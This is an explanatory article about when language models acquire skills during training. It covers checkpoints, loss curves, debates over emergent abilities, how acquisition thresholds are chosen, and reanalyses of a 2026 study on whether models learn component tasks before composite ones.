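# The order in which language models learn skills during training

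## How a model is trained and what its checkpoints can show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random and which training adjusts little by little. Abilities such as copying a word, forming a plural, recalling a capital city or adding two numbers appear at different points in training. Researchers study the order using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals. They can test each checkpoint like a finished model, so a series from one training run gives a rough record of when each ability appeared.

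### Prediction, loss and steps

Training a language model consists of repeating one exercise on real text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is usually estimated at three quarters of an English word, but the ratio varies with the text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a main corpus whose 3.48 trillion words make up 3.90 trillion tokens, or nearly 0.9 words per token.

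Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. At each position it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers watch the average over all positions during a run. Some prefer its exponential, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing among. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure.

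In each training step, the software computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that loss, and makes those changes. The learning rate sets their size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia models for research of this kind (*Pythia*, 2023). These models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens in all. Within such a run, either steps or tokens can be used to measure progress, but the same step number can correspond to different amounts of text in different models. Step 10,000 comes after 21 billion tokens in a Pythia run and after 98 billion in the run that *K2-V2* (2025) documents, which uses batches nearly five times as large.

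### The phases of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. For OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, it used at least 90% of the computation, on text mostly from the web. Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, used most of the rest. In this phase, the team switched to selected documents and synthetic mathematics problems while lowering the learning rate steadily to zero. The K2-V2 team instead kept the rate low and constant during mid-training, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage of training on long documents.

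Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, although that stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A skill that a model gains only in post-training will be missing from all its pretraining checkpoints, however closely spaced they are.

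The OLMo 2 team ran mid-training three times for its 7-billion-parameter model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three results, so the final model is not the last checkpoint of any single run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which follows OLMo 2 through all its training phases, uses one of the three runs to represent the others.

### Seeds and shuffled data

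Two runs of the same recipe give different models when they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. To see how much depends on it, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times with new seeds. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed also produces sequences that no other run contains. Repeated runs like these are needed to tell whether skills appear in a regular order or whether the order seen in one run is an accident.

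Shuffling also means that a pretraining corpus normally doesn't put addition before algebra the way a school syllabus does. For Amber, a model with 7 billion parameters, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, pooled seven sources, applied "a global permutation" and cut the result into 360 chunks, so the first chunk holds about the same blend of web pages, code and scientific papers as the last. If the model still learns addition before algebra, the cause must lie in its architecture and the way training adjusts it, together with the statistics of the data. Biderman and colleagues also found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect the chance that a model memorised it.

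People still shape those statistics. The K2-V2 team removed duplicates from its web text so that it could choose which documents to repeat. Some developers train on ordinary language and on code in separate stages, and mid-training deliberately changes the data mixture. The order in which skills appear during such training may therefore partly reflect the developers' choices.

### How a smooth loss curve can hide sudden gains

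Loss usually falls smoothly during pretraining, but *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as arriving at sudden transition points. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model can't yet close brackets, match verbs to their subjects, or add two-digit numbers. Its errors on the tokens that require these skills add 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to the average loss, respectively, and all other text contributes a constant 2.00. The model then learns each skill completely between one checkpoint and the next.

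| Checkpoint | Closes brackets | Matches verbs | Adds numbers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 2.70 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 2.30 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 2.10 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 2.00 |

The loss at these four checkpoints follows a gently flattening curve, even though the model learned each skill suddenly. With thousands of skills instead of three, the curve would also look smooth between checkpoints. The quantization hypothesis holds that real loss curves form in much the same way.

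The contributions in the table are also on the high side. If a skill affects only one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on that token by 5, the average loss falls by 0.000005, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

A model's scores on different tests can change in different ways during training. Liu, Qiao and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on all 360 Amber checkpoints. Scores on HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) and ARC (school science questions) rose throughout. The score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell at first and then rose. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, seemed to decline.

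### Frequency and the long tail

A few words, facts and kinds of problem are very common in text, and a vast number are rare. The pattern is often close to a power law, in which an item's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to a negative power: f(r) = C/r^a. With a = 1, the item at rank 1,000 occurs a thousandth as often as the item at rank 1. In an idealised list of a million items that follows this rule, the top thousand account for about half of all occurrences, and the other 999,000, known as the long tail, account for the rest. The relation between loss and scale also follows a power law. As developers add parameters or data, loss falls towards a floor, and each further improvement of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or data than the last.

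A model must learn some things late simply because they are rare in its training data. A fact that occurs 100 times in OLMo 2's 3.90 trillion tokens of pretraining data would appear about once every 9,300 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model, which trains on 4.2 million tokens per step. Common words appear thousands of times in every step. The effect of frequency also varies during training. In Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy did not correlate with the frequency of the relevant terms until after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation.

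### The public model suites

Developers usually release only a model's final weights. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that intermediate pretraining checkpoints are relatively rare. Research on the order of learning therefore depends on a few projects that publish them.

| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion | 154 per model |
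| Amber (LLM360, 2023) | 7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| CrystalCoder (LLM360, 2023) | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI, from 2024) | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | thousands across the family |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion, then 150 or 200 billion in later stages | all that the team saved, from every stage |
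| K2-V2 (LLM360, 2025) | 70 billion | about 12 trillion in pretraining | the training history |

Pythia is the oldest and weakest of these, but it is still used because all its sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and a public tool reconstructs the contents of every batch. A researcher can therefore count how often a fact appeared in the training data before a model first answered correctly. Researchers can also use checkpoints to run experiments. Biderman and colleagues retrained Pythia models over the last 7% and the last 21% of their runs with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measures of gender bias on a targeted benchmark fell. This is stronger evidence that the data caused the effect than any comparison of finished models could provide. Newer suites also allow such experiments. *SwaFlow* (2026) offers 386 training states from which anyone can resume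 training, though for a less common type of language model.

The spacing between checkpoints limits what they can show. Liu, Sun and colleagues sampled checkpoints from Pythia, LLM360, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 roughly every 20 billion tokens. In the small models that van der Wal and colleagues studied, accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and internal representations of grammar had largely settled by step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens. If checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart, nearly all of this change would fall between two neighbouring ones, and skills learned one after another would seem to be learned at the same time.

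The leading laboratories do not publish their checkpoints, though they have begun to share some loss data. In November 2026 Pachocki released loss figures for OpenAI's base models, after some hesitation because they let competitors see where the company stands. Kaplan responded in December with a curve for Anthropic's models and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Both releases show progress from one model to the next, not how a single model changes during training. Anyone who applies findings about the order of learning to the strongest current models is therefore extrapolating from smaller open ones.

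### Three meanings of "earlier"

The claim that one skill comes earlier than another can refer to a single training run. For example, a model might pass a copying test after 10 billion tokens and an arithmetic test after 200 billion. The architecture and training recipe stay the same, and only the amount of training differs.

It can also refer to size. A model with 1 billion parameters may finish training able to copy but not to calculate, while one with 12 billion can do both. This differs from learning a skill later in training, since the small model might never learn arithmetic however long it trained. A large model also doesn't simply go through the same sequence faster. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that, on a small set of simple tasks, Pythia models of different sizes tend to develop abilities after about the same number of tokens. *A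 Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys other research that treats the loss a model has reached as a better guide to its abilities than its parameter count. On that view, a larger model should gain hard skills sooner because it reaches a given loss in fewer tokens. The two findings may apply to different tasks, and neither means that size can replace training time.

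The third meaning concerns successive releases, as when this year's model can do something last year's could not. Almost everything changes between releases, including size, data, training methods and post-training. Most of the evidence on the order of learning comes from single runs, while safety testing often relies on the sequence of releases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, judged in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that further development over the next six months would pose low risk if trends held. It based this partly on the trend across previous models, and added that it could not rule out a break. Such trends do break, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gives an example. It examined 13 OpenAI base models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early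 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Researchers study the order of learning for both scientific and practical reasons. Kendiukhov argues that developers could watch for precursors of unsafe behaviour during training and intervene, whereas tests of a finished model can only diagnose it. A precursor task applies the same idea by using success on an easier task as a warning that a dangerous capability is near. For example, a developer worried about models that break into computer networks might first check whether a model can find a known flaw in a short program. The warning is useful only if models reliably learn the easier skill first, and early enough for developers to act.

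Whether it does depends on what determines the order in which models learn skills. If models learn what people would call prerequisites first, then an expert who can break a dangerous task into parts can also say what to test for. If the order follows the statistics of the training data, it could differ from the order of prerequisites in the fields that matter most. Text on dangerous subjects may be scarce, or developers may have removed some of it, so the training data may contain few examples of the supposedly easier step.

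## What it means to say that a skill has been learned

To explain the order in which models learn skills, researchers first need to determine when in training a model learns each one, and the answer depends heavily on how they test for each skill.

### Skill, task and acquisition time

A task is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A skill is whatever in the model enables it to answer such questions, including ones that were not in its training data. Researchers infer skills from performance on tasks. For example, Liu, Sun and colleagues test whether a model can form English gerunds by showing it a few solved examples and then a new verb, such as "run", for which the correct answer is "running". A model that fails may be unable to form gerunds, or it may not have inferred the task from the examples. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions an argument that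 many seemingly new abilities of larger models come from better use of such examples and from post-training that teaches models to follow instructions.

The acquisition time of a task is the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy reaches a chosen threshold:

t* = min { t : a(t) ≥ θ }

Here a(t) is the accuracy at checkpoint t, and θ is the threshold, often 0.5 or 0.8.

A model can have a skill in weaker or stronger senses. Suppose it should prefer "are" to "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". In the weakest sense, information about whether the subject is singular or plural can be read from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. Researchers check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell singular subjects from plural ones using those numbers alone. In a stronger sense, the model itself prefers "are", but only with help,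 such as a few solved examples or a carefully worded prompt. In the strongest sense, it gets such sentences right nearly every time, however the prompt is worded. A model can meet these three standards at different points in training. An acquisition time describes the model's behaviour under one particular prompt, and a different prompt might have revealed the skill earlier.

### Choices that move the date

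On a small test, a model can cross the accuracy threshold by luck, which is a false crossing. Liu and colleagues use between 5 and 1,000 questions per task. With 10 questions and a threshold of 50%, a model whose true accuracy is 30% has a 15% chance of reaching the threshold at any one checkpoint. Over five checkpoints, the chance of at least one false crossing would be 56% if luck varied independently between them.

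One remedy is to require the model to reach the threshold at several checkpoints in a row. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on eight kinds of exercise, from copying digits to multiplication, and counted a skill as acquired only once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints. In the example above, three lucky scores in a row would have a probability of 0.3%. But researchers usually reuse the same questions at every checkpoint, so a model can still pass by luck if those questions suit it. Longer tests protect better against lucky scores, and Billa used 1,000 questions for each exercise.

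The threshold must also be well above what guessing achieves. Some of Liu and colleagues' logic tasks have 12 true-or-false questions. A model that guesses will get more than half right 39% of the time, but at least 80% right only 2% of the time.

Closely spaced checkpoints can separate skills that a model learns in quick succession. Billa saved the models every 100 steps early in training and found that the smallest one learned to copy five digits at step 700 and to tell whether a six-bit string has odd or even parity at step 900.

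Some tasks do not reach the threshold before training ends. Liu and colleagues put all of these in last place, as if the model had learned them just after the end of the run. Dropping them would remove the hardest tasks from the comparison, but if they are kept, two weak models that fail the same 20 tasks will appear to agree about those tasks, although the results don't show the order in which either model would learn them. A model may also have been able to learn a failed task with more training. Billa's largest model did not learn to multiply two-digit numbers, but its training stopped at step 18,000, and the four smaller models that did learn this needed between 43,000 and 56,000 steps.

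### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is the same accuracy for every model, while a relative threshold is a fraction of each model's best accuracy on the task. The invented scores below show how the choice of threshold can reverse the order of learning. They give the percentage of correct answers for two skills in a strong and a weak model at six checkpoints, measured in billions of training tokens.

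| Model and skill | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | Reaches 50% | Reaches half its own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, plurals | 30 | 60 | 85 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Strong, translation | 5 | 15 | 35 | 65 | 85 | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| Weak, plurals | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 80 | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| Weak, translation | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | never | 100 |

With the absolute threshold, both models learn plurals before translation. With the relative threshold, the strong model still learns plurals first, but the weak model learns translation first. The weak model's best translation score is 12%, so it passes the relative threshold at 6%, when it still gets almost every translation wrong.

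The reversal can also happen when the weak model does learn to translate. If its translation scores were 5, 30, 40, 45, 52 and 55%, it would reach 50% after 250 billion tokens, later than it does for plurals, but it would reach half its best score after 100 billion, earlier than it does for plurals.

Liu and colleagues prefer absolute thresholds for this reason, and they found much weaker agreement between models when they used relative ones. They suggest that an absolute threshold marks when a model becomes able to carry out the computation. A relative threshold instead marks when a model has made most of the progress it will ever make. That can be useful to know about a single model, but it is a poor basis for comparing a weak model with a strong one.

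### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls abilities "emergent" if small models lack them, large models have them, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. Both papers compare models of different sizes, but the argument about scoring applies equally to checkpoints of a single model.

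Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, exact-match accuracy, the chance that the whole answer is right, is about p^L. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts exact-match accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising it to 0.9 lifts accuracy to 59%. Over the same steps, the expected number of wrong digits, L(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The model improves steadily, but exact match makes the improvement look sudden and late. Short tests exaggerate the effect, because at p = 0.2 the model gets about one sum in 3,000 right and will usually score zero on a test of 100.

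Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly rather than in jumps. When they kept exact match but added questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They concluded that some reported cases of sudden improvement were artefacts, but did not claim that models never gain abilities suddenly.

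Several researchers responded to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Jason Wei argued that exact match is the right metric for arithmetic because only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li pointed out that the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show a jump, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin argued that some jumps persist even with scores that give partial credit.

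The best evidence for Tamkin's point comes from training checkpoints. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On the exam questions of MMLU, all three stayed at the guessing level of 25% until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave the correct option, a graded score, followed the same pattern. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions cannot explain the delay, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start. Another graded measure, the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the predicted probabilities, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not reflect progress on the task.

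The value of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes two models with the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the type of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent, including a graded score, separate results for easy and hard questions, and different prompts.

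How suddenly a skill arrives doesn't determine whether it arrives before another skill. Exact-match accuracy reaches a threshold θ when per-token accuracy p reaches θ^(1/L), where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For a five-token answer and a 50% threshold, p must reach 0.87. If two tasks have answers of the same length, both need the same per-token accuracy to reach the threshold, so measuring exact match makes both curves steeper without changing which crosses first.

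When tasks have answers of different lengths, the one with longer answers can get a later date even if the model is equally good at each token, because a one-token answer needs only p = 0.5 to reach the same threshold. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model must translate "hello" into French and give only the first letter, "b". In another, it must translate the word, capitalise it and reverse it, giving "RUOJNOB". The second task is surely harder, but part of any gap between their dates may come from its longer answer.

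The choice of threshold can also change the order in which skills count as learned. If one skill starts improving early but improves slowly, and another starts late but improves quickly, the first may count as learned before the second at a threshold of 20% but after it at 80%.

A graded score still requires choosing a threshold. Billa also dated each skill to the point in training when the average log-probability of the correct answer was halfway between its initial and final values. These dates were 3 to 15 times earlier than those from the accuracy rule, at a stage when the models typically got between 0 and 15% of the answers right. Such a date shows that learning is under way, but not that the model can do the task.

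### Skills that ordinary prompts do not show

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and the others never did. The researchers then exaggerated the colour values in the prompt or added the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal numbers. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000 but not before, so the interventions probably did not supply the skill. In a test with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts failed to produce women with hats even after 2 million steps, but interventions succeeded.

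These were image models, mostly toy ones. For language models, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a similar delay and a likely cause. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix, which they call the readout. Training has to adjust the readout as well as the hidden states. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. Graded scores have the same problem because they also depend on the readout.

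He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed in how fast the readout learned. The gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 at the normal speed and by step 2,048 with a slow readout, and the final loss was almost the same. They ran each setting only once. Delays this short matter only for studies with closely spaced checkpoints early in training.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, report a gap that lasted longer. They altered an OLMo 3 model's internal numbers while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. However, the same probe scored 37.2% on the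 untrained network, so part of what it detects does not come from learning.

Comparisons between probes and behaviour can also exaggerate the gap between them if the probe is scored on single tokens and the model on whole answers. Just before Billa's smallest model learned to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, a probe predicted 76% of the answer's tokens, while the model got 44% of whole answers right. If errors were independent, 76% accuracy on each digit of a three-digit product would make 44% of whole answers right (0.76³), so the difference in scoring could account for the entire gap. The same calculation for copying five digits, where the probe scored 81% per token, gives about 35% (0.81⁵), but the model got no answers right, so the difference in scoring cannot account for the entire gap there.

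A skill can appear in a model's behavior before an internal measure detects it. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make checkpoints of CrystalCoder sound angry by adding a fixed "anger" direction to their hidden states. This had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted to. Using this kind of steering to date the skill would have placed it too late.

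## The order found in public checkpoints

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, shared across different models, with simple skills coming before the skills built from them. The researchers also expect tasks with similar internal representations in a model to have similar learning curves.

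### Models, tasks and checkpoints

The checkpoints come from nine models in four public families: OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion), LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder (7 billion each) and Pythia (410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion). The paper's introduction also gives the number as nine, but the main table of results includes a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, and the headline figure of 45 pairs requires ten models, since nine give only 36. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the average correlation in that table is 0.81 with the tenth model and 0.82 without it.

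The 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks are all scored by exact match. The simple tasks include capitalizing letters, forming plurals, translating single words and naming capital cities. Some come from a 1976 kit of cognitive tests for people. Each composite chains two or three simple operations. One, for example, turns "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". The components are therefore prerequisites by design. Liu and colleagues stress that they do not claim a model computes the answer in these steps, and it might well learn some composites directly.

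They sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens. These numbers are inconsistent for the longer runs, because 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. A spacing of 20 billion is plausible for the Pythia runs, which end at 300 billion tokens.

### From copying to reasoning

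The table shows the broad order that they report. Individual tasks can fall earlier or later than others of their kind.

| Place | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Early | String operations | b → B |
| Early | Fact extraction | "John gave 5 apples to Mary." How many apples? → 5 |
| Early | Coreference (finding what a pronoun refers to) | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who would be late? → Alice |
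| Middle | Logic | Rain makes the ground wet, and it is raining. Is the ground wet? → yes |
| Middle | Simple world knowledge | Afghanistan → Kabul |
| Late | Multistep arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 → 28 |
| Late | Harder reasoning | Which group breaks the pattern: QPPQ, HGHH, TTTU, DDDE or MLMM? → QPPQ |

Models learn to change the form of a word, such as "run" to "running", after they learn to switch between capital and small letters and before they learn to translate. They learn most composites late, and some never reach the threshold.

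Two other papers support the view that models learn to copy early. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found no ability to copy repeated random sequences in OLMo 2 after 1 billion tokens, but a clear ability by 21 billion. That whole change falls between two consecutive checkpoints used by Liu and colleagues. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts made of labeled examples. At the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens, the model could already repeat a label that recurred in the prompt. It did not learn to hold back a label when none recurred until some point between 315 and 839 billion tokens, and it never learned to choose a label by the class of the example.

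### How far the models agree

For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 80%, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. The 45 correlations range from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, and all are far above what chance would produce. Model size appears to matter more than training data. CrystalCoder's training data lean towards code, yet its task order has a correlation of 0.92 with that of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The smallest OLMo 2 model's order correlates more strongly with that of Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with that of the largest OLMo 2 model (0.72).

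Some of this agreement may come from tasks that both models failed, since unlearned tasks tie for last place. Suppose two models fail the same 20 of 91 tasks and learn the other 71 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.52. If they failed the same 40, it would be 0.81, the same as the average in the study. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the models failed, but 14 of the 38 composites involve reversing a word, and accuracy on such composites usually stayed at zero throughout training.

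The correlations between the stronger models are therefore more informative, since these models presumably fail fewer tasks. The two larger OLMo 2 models and Olmo 3 all correlate with one another at 0.93. These three share a developer, but CrystalCoder, from a different developer, correlates with Olmo 3 at 0.92. Correlations this high would be hard to explain by shared failures alone.

A second analysis, of nine models and 36 pairs, compares different definitions of acquisition time:

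| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation under relative thresholds to the misleadingly early dates these thresholds give weak models. The two lowest values in the table fit this explanation, since both come from comparing OLMo 2 13B with the much weaker Pythia 1.4B. But relative thresholds also break up the block of shared failures by giving each task that a model never masters its own date, and this alone could cause part of the drop. One could separate the two effects by recomputing the correlations under absolute thresholds using only the tasks that both models eventually learn.

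These comparisons also use only one training run per model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the same skill can appear at different points in Pythia runs that differ only in their random seed, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

### An earlier result from RoBERTa

Researchers had already found a coarser version of this order in an older kind of language model. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021; a different Liu) retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. They saved about 62 checkpoints and tested each for grammar, facts, common sense and reasoning.

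On one set of grammar tests, the model made 97% of its total improvement in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed more than half of training to make the same share of its improvement. It never learned many of the reasoning tasks. For example, it did no better than guessing when asked which of two objects is larger.

The team then trained new models on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and on corpora of different sizes. The broad order stayed the same, but the speed varied. The model trained on stories was very slow to learn facts, probably because stories contain few of them. The 97% mark is a relative threshold, but that matters little here because the main finding concerns different kinds of knowledge within one model.

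*Probing Across Time* compared broad categories of knowledge, so it could not test whether a model learns the parts of a task before the whole. The 2026 study includes composite tasks, which allow this test.

### Do components come before composites?

Liu and colleagues report that the composite task appeared no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases (71%). It appeared before one component in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both in the other three, which they call strong inversions.

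The paper does not explain where the 76 cases come from. There are 38 composites, so the count may cover each one in two models or at two thresholds. It is probably not a count of links between composites and components, because 34 composites chain two operations and four chain three, which makes 80 links. It also can't cover every composite in all nine models, which would make 342 cases.

"No earlier" includes ties. If a model learns to form plurals and to write them in capitals between the same two checkpoints, the two skills count as being in the expected order, even if the model learned the composite first. If a model learns neither a component nor its composite, the two tie for last place.

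Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed the accuracy curves that the team released for four models, using 29 tasks with 46 links between a composite and a component. The component came first or tied with the composite in 63 to 69% of comparisons, depending on the threshold, and in 74 to 87% on a second selection of tasks. With ties removed from the first selection, the component came first in only 25 to 28% of the remaining comparisons. These figures imply that about half of all comparisons in the first selection were ties, the component came first in roughly one in eight, and the composite came first in about a third.

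Faults in the tests seem to cause many of the inversions, so they are probably weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they look. They are concentrated in tasks where the model must give part of a word, and where the simple version requires a stricter answer format than the composite. At one OLMo 2 checkpoint, the model scored only 7% on the simple first-letter task, but it could evidently find first letters, because it scored 81% when it had to give them as capitals. All three strong inversions in the original study involve this same simple task, so they probably reflect its format.

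Some composites also have no real second step. For example, writing a plural in lowercase is the same task as forming the plural if the answer is already lowercase. Other composites in the released data ask for the first character of a single letter. Wang found six such tasks among the 20 composites in the first selection, and they account for 14 of the 46 links. For these tasks, any difference in timing between component and composite is noise. The evaluation code adds to that noise because it gives simple tasks the same worked examples at every checkpoint but draws new ones for composites, which gives a composite extra chances to cross the threshold early by luck.

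The count without ties may also understate the support for the expected order, because it leaves out tasks that never reach the threshold. If a model learns to translate a word but never learns to translate and reverse one, the result supports the expected order but is not counted. Wang also compared tasks by the area under their accuracy curves, which needs no threshold and is larger when a model learns a task earlier or scores higher on it. On that measure, components came first in 62% of comparisons on the first selection of tasks and 78% on the second.

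If components matter to the order of learning, models should agree more about the order of a composite task and its component than about the order of that composite and an unrelated simple task. Agreement, measured by area under the curve, was 0.91 for the related pairs and 0.86 for the unrelated ones. When Wang compared the two kinds of pair within each composite, the average gap shrank to 0.03, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Models agree about the order of composites and simple tasks in general, and these data show little extra agreement when the simple task is a component of the composite.

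The released curves therefore support the view that models loosely tend to learn composite skills later than their components. The curves are too coarse, and the tests too uneven, to show that a model must learn each component first.

### Predicting learning curves from function vectors

Liu and colleagues also asked whether they could tell from a model's internal numbers when it would learn a task. They used function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task inside the model. Researchers extract it while the model reads solved examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. If they add the vector to the model's internal numbers while it reads a new country name without examples, the model tends to give that country's capital.

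In the original method, these vectors come from a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes how to find them. Researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Next, they run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing the head's normal output with the saved average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. They repeat this for every head to find which ones matter most.

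Liu and colleagues used selected heads for only one model, OLMo 2 13B. For the other eight, they used the whole hidden state of one layer at the last token before the answer, averaged over prompts that the model answered correctly. They chose the layer partly by how well they could rebuild a composite task's vector from the vectors of its component tasks. Todd and colleagues had found that adding function vectors could, to some extent, make a model perform a combined task.

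To predict the learning curve of a composite task, the researchers set its curve aside and measure how close its vector v_c is to the vectors of the other tasks. After scaling all the vectors to length 1, they define the similarity of two tasks as

K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical vectors and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. A method called kernel ridge regression then turns the similarities into one weight per known task:

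w = (K + λI)⁻¹ k_c

Here K is the table of similarities among the known tasks, I is the identity matrix, k_c lists their similarities to the held-out task, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The predicted accuracy at checkpoint t is the weighted sum of the known tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint:

â_c(t) = Σ w_i a_i(t)

The weights depend only on the vectors, so they are the same at every checkpoint. For example, if the weights were 0.7 and 0.3 for two known tasks and zero for the rest, and the model scored 40% and 60% on those two, the predicted score would be 46%.

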